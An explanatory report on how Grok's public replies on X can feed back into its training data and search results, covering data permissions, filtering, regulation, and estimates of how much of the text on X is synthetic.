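# Feedback loops when a chatbot posts on the platform it is trained on

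## What the loop is and which companies run one

In a platform loop, a chatbot's posts on a social platform return, directly or through people, to the same chatbot as training data or search results. This can happen when its builder trains it on the platform's posts or lets it search them while it answers. The clearest example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers users in public on X, formerly Twitter. xAI and X have had the same owner since March 2025. Meta, Weibo and Tencent also run assistants on platforms they own, though not all of them have every part of the loop in place.

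Synthetic text is text generated by a language model, whoever posts it, and the synthetic share of a body of text is the fraction that is synthetic. The worry about the loop is that a rising synthetic share could make later models blander, more repetitive or more confident in old mistakes. It is hard to say how far that worry applies to X, because the separate links of the loop are publicly documented but the amount of Grok's own output that enters its training is not.

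### How a language model takes in text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, engineers run a huge corpus through the model and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it gives the token that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when the model gives the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 when it gives it one in a hundred.

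The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If 3 percent of sentences with a certain beginning end in a certain rare word, a well-trained model gives that word a probability of about 3 percent after that beginning. The formula is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the sentence, so adding a large amount of chatbot text to the corpus shifts the frequencies and, with them, the model's probabilities.

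A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it to do so in post-training, using examples of good answers and rewards. The rewards can come from human raters, from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, or from another model. Post-training usually uses much less text than pretraining, and each example more directly affects how the chatbot talks, so a modest number of old chatbot replies could matter more at this stage than in the pretraining corpus. Users supply some of the material for post-training. For example, xAI's *Consumer FAQs* invite them to rate Grok's responses and explain what was wrong with a bad one.

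Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. The chatbot's software runs a search and adds the text of the posts or pages it finds to the model's input, alongside the user's question. The model then generates an answer from the combined input. If the answer is posted publicly, it stays on the platform.

### One reply on its way round

Suppose a user of X posts that a small town's bridge opened in 1931. A second user doubts the date and tags Grok in a reply to ask whether it is right. X says on its help page that Grok can search public posts and the web in real time, and that the system determines for each question whether to search. Grok wrongly answers that the bridge opened in 1934. The reply appears in the thread under Grok's account name, where anyone can read it.

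X's ranking system now affects how many people see Grok's reply. Social platforms commonly order posts by the likes, replies and reposts they expect each one to receive, which is called engagement ranking. A reply may reach thousands of people if it appears near the top of a busy thread, or only the person who asked if it appears further down. Either way, X stores the post with its author, its time and a link to the surrounding conversation. The wrong date can then return to Grok through retraining, retrieval or human readers.

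The slow route is retraining, in which xAI may collect the reply with other posts from X as data for a later model. X states that it may share public posts with xAI for training and fine-tuning, along with users' "interactions, inputs and results with Grok", subject to settings that users can change. The results are Grok's own output, so the permission covers what Grok writes as well as what users write. xAI could still remove every post by the Grok account before training, and it has not published enough about its data to show whether it does.

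Release dates give a rough idea of how fast the loop runs. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June revision of a share prospectus first filed in May, lists four major versions of Grok since November 2023, plus variants. Smaller updates are much more frequent. On the company's 4 August earnings call, chief executive Elon Musk described Grok 4.5 as a July release and said he expected Grok 4.6 within about a week and Grok 4.7 in three or four weeks (transcript, SpaceX, 2026). These updates may involve only new post-training on an older base model, so the schedule does not show that posts from July reached a model in August. It does suggest that posts could reach a model through post-training within weeks, though months is a safer guess for a new pretraining run.

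The size of the effect depends on Grok's share of the training data as well as on speed. X says Grok's pretraining data comes from publicly available sources and from data sets that human reviewers checked, so posts from X are at most part of it. If posts from X made up 5 percent of a corpus's tokens and Grok had written 2 percent of those, its replies would make up 0.1 percent of the corpus. Both percentages are hypothetical, since xAI publishes neither. Developers can also sample some sources more heavily than others, which would raise or lower Grok's share.

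Retrieval can bring the date back without any retraining, as soon as X has indexed the post. Another user asks Grok about the bridge an hour later, Grok searches X, and the search returns the earlier reply. If the search system does not exclude Grok's own posts or mark them as such, the reply looks like any other source in the model's input, and the new answer may repeat the 1934 date. The new answer is also public, so if it repeats the date, a third search would find the date in two posts.

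The route through human readers can take any amount of time. Someone who saw the reply may post a screenshot within a minute, mention 1934 in a local history group next month, or believe it for years. Once a person restates the date in their own words, the post comes from a human account and shows no sign of Grok. xAI would still collect that post even after deleting everything by the Grok account from its training data. People also pass on turns of phrase and ways of framing a dispute, which are harder to trace than a date. Whatever readers write on X then becomes available for retraining and retrieval.

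### Who owns X, xAI and Grok

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and founded xAI in March 2023. xAI released the first version of Grok in November 2023 to paying subscribers of the platform, by then renamed X. Grok had been on X for about sixteen months when X and xAI merged.

According to SpaceX's prospectus, xAI acquired X's parent company effective 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026. SpaceX accounts for both mergers as deals between entities under common control, meaning that the same person controlled buyer and seller. That person therefore remained in charge of the platform loop, but the supply of posts to the model builder changed from an arrangement between two companies to an internal matter of one group. SpaceX now reports X, Grok and the data centers behind them as a single AI segment.

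xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October; "xAI" below refers to the business under all three names. SpaceX went public in June 2026, so it now has to publish quarterly accounts that cover X. The corporate structure may change again, since SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter mentions that the company is evaluating a combination with Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs, but has not reached an agreement.

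### How many posts and how many people

In the May version of the prospectus, SpaceX reported about 550 million monthly users and about 350 million daily posts across X and Grok. About 117 million of the users had used Grok's AI features. Any estimate of the loop depends on how SpaceX defines these three figures.

The 550 million figure covers both X and Grok. SpaceX counts anyone with a registered account who opened either one at least once in 30 days, and tries not to count people twice if they use both. Some of these people use the Grok app and never open X. Social Media Today, a trade publication, reported that X alone had about 550 million users and calculated that only around 21 percent of X users were using Grok. The 21 percent is actually a share of the combined audience. The prospectus gives no separate figure for X, so nobody outside the company can calculate the share of X users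 who use Grok.

By SpaceX's count, the part of that audience using Grok's features grew by nearly a third between the end of December 2025 and the end of March 2026, from 89 million to 117 million people. The combined total grew about 6 percent, from 520 million to 550 million. SpaceX identifies Grok users by where their requests to its servers come from. People who only read Grok's replies in other people's threads are presumably not among the 117 million, though they can also help bring Grok's words back into its training data.

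The figure for posts is the loosest of the three. SpaceX's definition of daily posts counts original posts, replies, quotes, media and plain reposts, which add no new text. It also counts what Grok provides to users, and warns that the total "may include posts generated by AI or accounts managed by AI." The 350 million therefore includes an unstated amount of synthetic text and cannot be used as a count of human posts to compare with Grok's.

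According to Social Media Today, X claimed 500 million posts a day in 2023, made up of 100 million original posts, 100 million replies and 300 million quotes and reposts. If the same proportions held in 2026, about 140 million of the 350 million would be original posts or replies, and the quotes would add some new text. SpaceX published no breakdown, and the 2023 count may have followed different rules, so the apparent fall from 500 million to 350 million is weak evidence that people are posting less.

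### Other companies with some of the links

A platform loop is complete when a company controls a model, the model's text appears publicly on the company's own platform, and that text can return to the model through training or search. Many companies meet two of these conditions. The table compares the better-known cases. Except for the row on X, it reflects features and policies that the companies introduced between 2023 and 2025 and that they often revise.

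| Company and assistant | Does the assistant write in public on the platform? | Do the platform's posts go into training? | Does the assistant look up the platform's posts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: Grok on X | Yes, in replies under its own account | X allows it, including Grok's own output | Yes |
| Meta: Meta AI on Facebook, Instagram and Threads | In places, such as answers to questions in Facebook groups | Yes, public posts on Facebook and Instagram | Partly, for answers in search |
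| Weibo: comment bot | Yes, in comments under users' posts, often unasked | Unclear; Weibo builds models but discloses little about their data | Through a separate AI search product |
| Tencent: Yuanbao in WeChat | Yes, when users tag it under articles and videos | Unclear | Yes, articles from public accounts |
| ByteDance: Doubao and the video app Douyin | Mainly private chats and search answers | Unclear | Yes, Douyin videos |
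| Reddit: Reddit Answers | No, answers appear on a search page outside the threads | Yes, but largely in the models of Google and OpenAI, which license the posts | Yes |
| Microsoft: writing tools on LinkedIn | Only through members, who publish the drafts under their own names | Yes, subject to members' settings | Not a main feature |

Meta comes closest to X in structure, and its platforms are far larger. It owns both the model and the networks, and it trains on public posts. But Meta's users have less often summoned a single bot account into arguments, and much of Meta AI's output stays in private chats, where other users cannot read or share it. Those chats may still reach the model, because Meta also trains on people's conversations with the assistant.

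On X, a user normally has to tag Grok before it replies, so the number of replies depends on how often users ask for one. Tencent's assistant works more like Grok than Weibo's bot does, since people call it into the comments. Weibo's bot comments on posts whose authors never called it, so the company can decide how many comments it posts. If Weibo trains on comment threads, which its public statements neither confirm nor rule out, it could raise the synthetic share of its own data by changing a setting.

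Reddit is a partial case because different companies run different parts of the loop. Reddit Answers summarizes users' posts but does not add its summaries to the threads as comments. Google and OpenAI train on the posts under license. When a user pastes an answer from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, into a Reddit post, OpenAI can get that text back through its license. This makes a loop of sorts between the two companies, with Reddit's moderators and voters in between.

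LinkedIn's tools draft text, but members publish nearly all of it from their own accounts, so a filter that looks for a bot's username would find little or nothing to remove. LinkedIn could in principle record which drafts came from its own tools, but some members may rewrite half a draft before posting it, and others may post text from a different chatbot.

### How this differs from training on the open web

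The web now contains text generated by earlier large language models, and a laboratory with no social network, such as Anthropic, collects some of it when it gathers pages for training. This includes text from the laboratory's own model, pasted into articles, reviews and forum posts, mixed with text from competitors' models and usually unlabelled. The laboratory did not put it there and does not control which pages become popular.

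On X, the path from a chatbot's output back to its training data is shorter than on the open web, and the same group controls most of it. The group runs the model, the account that posts, the ranking system that determines who sees the posts, the database that stores them, and the search tool that can retrieve them. A mistake in one part can therefore spread to the others without leaving the group. The feedback is also more specific than in an open-web corpus, which mixes the habits of many models, because the Grok account exposes users to one model's habits and those users' posts may train its successor.

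xAI is exposed to the open web as well. Grok's training data includes public sources beyond X, so other companies' chatbots can influence it there, and users bring text from those chatbots onto X under their own names. The advantage of owning the platform is that X knows exactly which posts came from the Grok account and could leave them out of a training set with one query to its database. It has no such record for a paragraph that somebody copied out of a private Grok chat, or got from ChatGPT, and posted as their own.

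## How posts become training data

Neither xAI nor Meta has disclosed whether it removes its own chatbot's posts before training. A post goes through several steps before a model trains on it, and engineers could remove the bot's posts at any of them. Both companies describe the first steps, permission and collection, in some detail, but cover the later ones in a phrase or two.

### Permission

X's terms of service include a license to use people's posts to train "machine learning and artificial intelligence models, whether generative or another type". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, captured this wording on 1 October 2026 (*License Includes AI and Machine Learning Training*, 2026). New terms took effect eight days later, but X's summary of the changes, *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), lists none to AI training.

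Users can limit this permission through a setting introduced in July 2024. X turned it on by default and did not publicize it, according to ABC News' *One Tech Tip*. At first, users could switch it off only on the website, as Windows Central's *Elon Musk calls Grok 'the most powerful AI by every metric'* (2024) reported. The setting then covered a user's posts and their "interactions, inputs and results" with Grok. The current version covers "public data" instead of posts, which X defines to include profiles, public audio conversations and metadata such as engagement and reposts. X can therefore pass on people's reactions to a post along with its text.

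Even after a user opts out, X and xAI may train on a conversation if the user rates one of Grok's answers in it with a thumbs up or down. X also warns that the opt-out does not stop Grok from learning from people's use of features it powers, such as recommendations, but does not explain what kind of learning it means. Making an account private keeps its posts out of training altogether, and out of Grok's search results.

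Each user sets the training opt-out individually, so its effect on Grok's public replies is unclear. If a user who has opted out tags Grok in a thread, the reply is one of that user's "results", which should stay out of training. But it is also a public post by the Grok account, which X could treat as ordinary public data. X does not explain which rule applies.

X also updated its policy in late 2024 to let outside "collaborators" train on users' data unless users opted out, Fortune (2024) reported. But since at least June 2025, X has barred developers from training large models on its content without such an arrangement, according to Vidonne (2025) in *X ban using its content or API*.

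Meta's permission is similar in scope. Its transparency page lists public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's interactions with Meta's AI features among the company's training data. The posts go back to 2007, according to GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI-training data*. Meta began using Europeans' public posts on 27 May 2025, with an opt-out, and excluded private WhatsApp messages. Fortune (2025) had reported the plan that April. Users elsewhere have less choice. An automated analysis of Meta's July 2026 terms by ConductAtlas (2026) found no direct opt-out for public content, though some countries' laws may provide one. Meta does not specify whether it trains on both the user's questions and the assistant's answers in Meta AI chats.

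### Collection

xAI trained Grok 4.5 on posts from X, according to a form that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. The form is better evidence of what xAI does than permission, which shows only what a company may do. The first version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dates from 8 July and lists "social media posts" without naming a platform. The revision of 12 August, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), names X as a source of text, images, audio and video.

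xAI had previously disclosed very little. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of the research center's December 2025 index, gave the company zero on every indicator for data sources, user data, synthetic data, processing and size. At about the same time, xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to Simpson (2026), xAI argues that the law violates its constitutional rights, including freedom of speech.

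xAI collected data for its latest models up to June 2026 and says it continues to refine them on newer data. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its Muse Spark model, which uses the same form as xAI's, gives the same cut-off and lists Facebook and Instagram as sources.

A platform's owner can copy posts and their metadata straight from its database. Engineers then turn these records into text for the model. If they treat each post as a separate document, Grok's replies appear without context. If they join a whole thread into one document, the model learns to predict Grok's reply from the human question before it, which is close to training it directly to answer as an earlier Grok did. Neither company has disclosed which format it uses.

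### Duplicates and quality filters

Developers remove repeated text because it wastes computing power and encourages a model to memorize. Finding exact copies is easy. To find near-copies, a common method cuts each text into overlapping runs of words and compares the two sets of runs, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is the number of runs the two texts share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Developers often delete one of the texts when the result exceeds about 0.7 or 0.8.

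Two replies about the bridge from the earlier example might read "the bridge opened in 1934 not 1931" and "records show the bridge opened in 1934". Each has five runs of three words. They share three, and there are seven different runs in all, so J is 3/7, about 0.43. Deduplication keeps both replies, and the model is trained on the wrong date twice. Deduplication is good at removing plain reposts and stock phrases, but much worse at removing one claim that a chatbot has worded in a hundred slightly different ways.

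xAI's August summary mentions deduplication, quality filtering and safety filtering for data from sources such as public repositories and online platforms. Meta says it removes duplicates and low-quality content. Neither gives its thresholds or defines quality.

A quality filter can raise the synthetic share of the training data. Many developers score text with a classifier, a small model trained to recognize writing like that in reference works or other trusted sources. A typical post is short, full of slang and hard to follow outside its thread. Grok's replies are usually in complete sentences with correct spelling, so such a filter would probably pass more of them. No published figures exist for either company's filters, so the pass rates here are hypothetical. If Grok wrote 2 percent of the text collected from X, and the filter kept 60 percent of Grok's text but only 20 percent of everyone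 else's, Grok's share of the remaining text would be nearly 6 percent. A filter that penalized stock chatbot phrasing would tend to lower that share.

### How much text X could supply

SpaceX reports 350 million posts a day on X. If the average post is 30 tokens, or a little over 20 English words, that would be 10.5 billion tokens a day and about 3.8 trillion a year. This is a rough upper estimate of the training data available. The usable amount is smaller because only about 140 million of the daily posts would be originals or replies if X's 2023 proportions still hold.

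For comparison, xAI reports that Grok 4.5's training text exceeds 10 trillion tokens. This is the top bracket on the EU form, so the true number could be several times larger.

| Assumption, at 30 tokens per post | Tokens per day | Tokens per year | One year's posts relative to 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 350 million posts | 10.5 billion | 3.8 trillion | 38% |
| Only the 140 million originals and replies | 4.2 billion | 1.5 trillion | 15% |
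| The same, if filters keep a tenth | 0.42 billion | 0.15 trillion | 1.5% |

The length of a post is the weakest assumption. Halving it to 15 tokens halves every figure in the table, while some languages need more tokens than English for the same sentence. X also holds posts going back to 2006, most of them from before chatbots could write fluently. An engineer who used the whole archive would have far more text than the table suggests, and a much smaller share of it would be synthetic than in this year's posts.

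Even so, the table suggests that X could be a substantial source for a corpus of this size, though not the main one. xAI lists scientific text, legal documents and source code alongside posts from X.

How much the posts affect the model also depends on the training mix, which gives each source a weight, the fraction of training tokens drawn from it. A run of T tokens passes over a source with N tokens and a weight of w about wT/N times. Suppose xAI gave X a weight of 3 percent in a run of 10 trillion tokens. The run would draw 300 billion tokens from X, and if only the 150 billion in the table's last row were available, the model would be trained on each post twice. A weight of 0.3 percent would leave four posts in five unused. xAI and Meta publish no weights, so the table shows only what X could supply, not what Grok was trained on.

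### Likes, ratings and chats in post-training

A social platform can supply both the example answers and the rewards that post-training uses. Likes are one possible basis for rewards. An engineer could take two replies to the same post, label the one with more likes as better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score r. In the standard method the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

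P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so a lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73 percent. The chatbot then goes through further training to produce replies that score highly. If some of the replies in the comparisons came from Grok, the audience's reactions to the old Grok would help shape the new one.

X allows itself to share the data needed to use likes and reposts as rewards, since both count as public data, but it has not disclosed whether xAI uses them this way. X does say that it may use conversations rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down for training and fine-tuning. The August form confirms that xAI trains on people's interactions with Grok, subject to their privacy settings. It does not specify how, or how much of that data comes from public threads on X.

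Grok 4.6, which went on the EU market on 12 August 2026, is Grok 4.5 with additional post-training, according to xAI's August summary. The new data included anonymized records of work in Cursor, a tool for programmers. xAI did not mention new posts from X in that update.

xAI does openly train Grok on text written by Grok. The August form lists synthetic data from Grok 4.3 and other models, and adds that the company's tutors, the people who write and check examples, used its models to create conversations for training. Meta likewise uses AI models to write "ideal responses" for Muse Spark. In both cases the company orders the text for a purpose, knows which model wrote it and can check it first. A reply that Grok dashed off in an argument between strangers has had none of that care, and if it comes back in a batch of posts from X, the engineers may not notice it.

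### Whether the bot's own posts are left out

The synthetic data section of the EU form asks only about data that the provider created, or had someone create, to train the model. Grok writes its replies on X to answer users, so a company could train on millions of its chatbot's public posts, list them under social media or user data, and still fill in the form correctly. The only exclusion that xAI names for data from X is for users who have opted out.

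X's help page and Meta's transparency page do not mention removing the bot's posts either. This is weak evidence that the posts stay in the training data, since companies rarely publish their filtering rules and xAI may well filter out the Grok account's posts.

### Legal limits on what companies may collect

The strongest outside limits on X's training data have come from Ireland. X runs its European business from there, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, against the company. In August 2024, the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order over Grok's training. X agreed to suspend its use of personal data from Europeans' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August (DPC, *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024).

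The case ended on 4 September 2024, when X made that commitment permanent and the court struck out the proceedings, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024). A lawyer told the court that the data had already been deleted, The Journal reported. Deleting posts from a data set does not by itself remove their influence from a model already trained on them. The commitment covered about three months of data and did not stop X from using later posts.

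The timing of X's opt-out seems to have been part of the problem. X told the Swiss data protection authority, the FDPIC, that it had introduced the opt-out on 16 July 2024. If the same date applied in the EU, X had been processing Europeans' posts for ten weeks before they could opt out. The FDPIC concluded in March 2025 that the opt-out satisfied Swiss law.

In April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok is lawful and transparent (Data Protection Commission, 2025). It does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026. Another Irish inquiry into X, from February 2026, concerns sexualized images made with Grok, not its training data.

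In November 2026 the commission intervened again, asking X to stop training on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relayed a Politico report. It is unclear whether Grok Bot includes the account that replies in public threads. If it does, the suspension may already keep part of the platform loop's text out of training.

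Private messages are now largely off limits for training in Europe. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies, which it did not name, had dropped plans to train on private communications that their AI agents could reach. The commission called such training a breach of the GDPR in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). Companies can still train on public posts, subject to opt-outs.

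Meta paused its plans for AI training in Europe in 2024 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) raised concerns, then revised them and went ahead in May 2025. The commission asked Meta to report that October on how well its safeguards were working, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025).

None of these cases was about synthetic text. Privacy law protects people, so it mainly affects the loop by removing human posts from the data. If opt-outs removed a fifth of the human text from X but left all of Grok's, a synthetic share of 2 percent would rise to about 2.5 percent. xAI could reverse this small increase by filtering out Grok's account.

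In the United States, X is trying to end the main federal order on its handling of user data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed the order in 2022, with a $150 million penalty, because Twitter had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people gave for account security. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reported that X wants the order to end at the close of 2026, sixteen years early. X argues that the staff responsible have left, that compliance costs millions of dollars for no valid purpose, and that lifting the order would protect free speech and help American AI. The FTC took public comments until 2 July 2026 and was due to vote afterwards.

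X's argument about AI is hard to reconcile with its practice. The company has been training Grok on Americans' posts by default while the order was in force, so it evidently did not need to end the order before it started. Ending the order would remove a layer of federal oversight from that training.

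## How much of the platform the chatbot writes

If xAI leaves Grok's posts in its training data, their effect depends first on how many there are. In autumn 2025 the Grok account posted roughly 300,000 replies a day on X, which was probably less than 1 percent of the platform's new text. People and other bots seem to post several times as much AI text as Grok does, but estimates of that amount are much rougher.

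### What researchers can count

Synthetic text gets onto X in three ways. The Grok account posts replies. People and automated accounts also post text they got from Grok or another model, and people quote or paraphrase Grok in their own posts.

Only the Grok account's replies are easy to count. A researcher with access to X's API, its interface for programmers, can request the number of replies the account posted in any hour without downloading them.

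AI text posted from a person's account usually has no label, so researchers estimate how much there is using detectors, programs that look for statistical traces of machine writing. The main studies leave out texts under 50 words, presumably including most posts on X, because they are too short for detectors to assess.

Quotes and paraphrases of the chatbot are even harder to count, because a text search misses screenshots and can't recognize paraphrases. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) reports users quoting earlier Grok replies to support a point instead of tagging Grok again, but gives no figure for how often.

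### Grok's replies in autumn 2025

The same study has the best count of Grok's activity. From 15 August to 17 November 2025, Mei and colleagues used X's API to count posts that mentioned @grok and replies from the Grok account, in all languages. They found an average of 23,194 mentions and 13,088 replies an hour, or about 557,000 mentions and 314,000 replies a day.

The chatbot answered an estimated 62 percent or so of requests. Dividing average hourly replies by average hourly requests gives 56 percent, and using the medians gives 68 percent, so three in five is a reasonable summary. X set tighter limits for users who did not pay, which may explain some of the unanswered requests.

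In the last seven days of August, users tagged Grok in 7.1 million posts, nearly twice the usual rate. A marketing video that the Grok account released on 27 August, which drew more than 78 million views, may have caused the jump. At a 62 percent reply rate, Grok would have posted about 630,000 replies a day that week. Grok has gained users since 2025, so the usual daily count may be higher now.

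The researchers sampled about 500 of Grok's English replies a day for closer study, drawing from each hour in proportion to its activity. They collected each reply with the post that prompted it and, where they existed, the post above that and the thread's first post. This gave them 41,735 interactions and 142,895 posts.

A language model then sorted the interactions by use, placing some in several categories. About 51 percent were requests for information, 22 percent were fact-checks, and in 19 percent the user wanted Grok to back up an argument. Around 37 percent of the conversations were about politics. Grok's replies are a small part of all text on X, but they could therefore be a much larger part of the text about a particular disputed claim.

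Few people see a typical reply from Grok. After 48 hours, half of the replies had 20 views or fewer, three-quarters had no likes, and 95 percent had no reposts. The posts that opened the same threads had a median of 39,304 views. Timing explains some of this difference, since users typically tagged Grok almost eight hours after the thread began, when most readers had moved on.

About 15 percent of the sampled replies were no longer retrievable after 48 hours. In most of the cases the researchers checked by hand, the post that prompted Grok was gone too. Whether such replies still reach a training set depends on when xAI copies the data and whether it later removes deleted posts.

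### GrokSet and the engagement gap

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected a second data set for *@GROKSET*. It covers an earlier and longer period, from March to early October 2025, and contains 182,707 threads with 1,098,394 posts. Software grouped the threads into 1,112 topics. The ten largest included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, Turkish-Kurdish relations, vaccine safety and racial disparities.

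Grok appears to have written more than a third of the posts in GrokSet. The researchers flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, or 0.09 percent of them, which implies about 400,000 replies in total. Grok's share is so high because the researchers collected its replies first and then rebuilt the conversation above each one. It doesn't measure Grok's share of posts on X as a whole, but a company that built its training data from conversations with Grok would get a similar mix.

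People engaged less with Grok's replies than with human ones. When the posts that opened each thread are excluded, Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes and 2.55 replies, while people's posts averaged 54.5 likes and 4.48 replies. Some threads are much more popular than others, so Migliarini and colleagues also used a statistical model to compare posts within the same thread. In that comparison, Grok's posts drew 8.3 percent fewer likes and 37.5 percent fewer replies than people's posts.

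They suggest that people reply less to Grok because of its neutral tone and lack of a social identity. A simpler explanation is that a user who has received an answer often has nothing to add. Grok's posts received slightly more quote posts, which share a post with a new audience and add a comment. The average was 0.68 for Grok's posts and 0.55 for human posts, though the margins of error overlap.

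Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes in GrokSet but 0.78 in the hourly sample from *Grok in the Wild*. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that GrokSet's method may favor busy or controversial threads, and *Grok in the Wild* measured likes after two days. The hourly sample better represents a typical reply, while GrokSet is more useful for comparing Grok with people in the same conversation. If Grok's replies get fewer likes than people's and xAI selected training data by engagement, Grok's share of that data would tend to be smaller.

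AI text posted by people does not seem to get less engagement, at least on LinkedIn. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Among posts by the same author, engagement was 1.5 percent higher for every 0.1 increase in the score. Differences in length, links and other features accounted for 92 percent of that association, so the AI posts may have received more engagement mainly because they were longer and had fewer links. LinkedIn posts are very different from replies on X, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI text posted under a person's name has the same engagement gap as Grok's.

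### AI text from other accounts

The most useful figure for X comes from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Its browser extension scores posts as people scroll past them, and users who opted in supplied about a million posts from five platforms in the spring and summer of 2026. Pangram flagged 10.0 percent of the posts from X and 4.4 percent of those from Reddit, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. The rates were higher for posts of more than 250 words, reaching about a third on X, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, and 41 percent on LinkedIn, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

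Pangram has a commercial interest in these results, since high rates help it sell detectors. 404 Media also disclosed that Pangram used to advertise with it. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argues that the true rates are probably higher because people who install a detector are more likely to mute accounts that post AI text.

That is plausible, but the sample could instead overstate the rate for the whole platform. It consists of posts that people saw, and feeds may show them more top-level posts than replies. Top-level posts on X may also be more likely to be AI-written, as they seem to be on Reddit, where 11.6 percent of top-level posts looked AI-written and about 98 percent of replies looked human.

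Detector errors matter too. If p is the true synthetic share, s the fraction of AI posts that the detector catches and f the fraction of human posts that it wrongly flags, then the flagged share q is

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f, so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Pangram estimates its false positive rate, f, at 1 in 10,000. At that rate, if its detector catches 90 percent of AI posts, an assumed figure, the 10.0 percent measured on X implies a true share of 11.1 percent. If f were 2 percent and the detection rate stayed the same, the true share would be 9.1 percent on X and 2.7 percent on Reddit. A modest error rate would therefore change the figure for X fairly little but account for a large part of Reddit's.

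*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that about 2.5 percent of 982,000 Reddit posts were AI-generated. Those posts date from January 2022 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the average includes almost a year with very little AI text.

Originality.ai, which sells AI detection, classified 53.7 percent of 3,368 long LinkedIn posts as likely AI, PPC Land reported. The posts came from just 99 influential profiles, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary members post. LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day, according to Fortune (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many get through.

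Pangram's sample leaves out Facebook and Instagram, so it gives no rate for Meta, the company closest to X in structure. A study hosted by Rutgers University may provide more data on X. The study is collecting AI-detection scores and engagement counts from volunteers' X and LinkedIn feeds, according to the Chrome Web Store listing for *Social AI Feed Detector*. It also uses Pangram's detector, so it will not be a fully independent check.

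### The wider web

Estimates for the web matter because Grok's training data includes public sources beyond X. The most careful estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by a team of mostly university researchers. They analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. They used two detectors and corrected for each one's errors, partly by checking how often it flagged pages from before 2022. They estimate that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a margin of about one percentage point. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year.

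The share of AI text was much lower on well-connected sites. It was 11.6 percent on the most central domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 percent on the least central, which include small businesses and personal sites. A developer who favors well-known sources would therefore collect less AI text than one who picks pages at random.

The Pew Research Center found a lower figure. In its sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI authorship, up from about 2 percent five years earlier (Fortune, 2026). Visokay and colleagues point out that Pew looked only at pages in English and did not correct for detector errors. Their own count includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited, which may explain part of the difference.

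*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) cites a much higher figure, 74 percent, for the share of newly indexed pages that may contain AI-generated or AI-modified text. The paper labels this figure a projection, and it covers only new pages rather than all the pages in an archive.

### A rough range for X

These figures allow a rough estimate of the synthetic share of X's new text. The table is based on 140 million original posts and replies a day, averaging 30 tokens each, as in the earlier estimate of X's training data. The calculation also assumes that Grok's replies average 60 tokens and that, for other accounts, a tenth of posts have at least 50 words and these contain 37 percent of all tokens. Neither X nor xAI publishes figures for any of these lengths.

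| Source of AI text | Assumption | Share of posts | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok account | 314,000 replies a day, the autumn 2025 average | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Grok account | 630,000 replies a day, as in the last week of August 2025 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Other accounts | AI wrote 10% of posts with at least 50 words and no shorter ones | 1% | 4% |
| Other accounts | AI wrote 10% of posts of every length | 10% | 10% |

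Together, these give a synthetic share of about 1 to 10 percent of posts, or 4 to 11 percent of tokens. The lower half of the range for posts seems more likely, because people have little reason to have a chatbot write a five-word reply, though spam accounts that reply automatically could raise the share. The share of tokens could also be higher than in the table, since AI text is more common in longer posts. Pangram's 10 percent may already include some of Grok's own replies, and none of the figures include human paraphrases of Grok.

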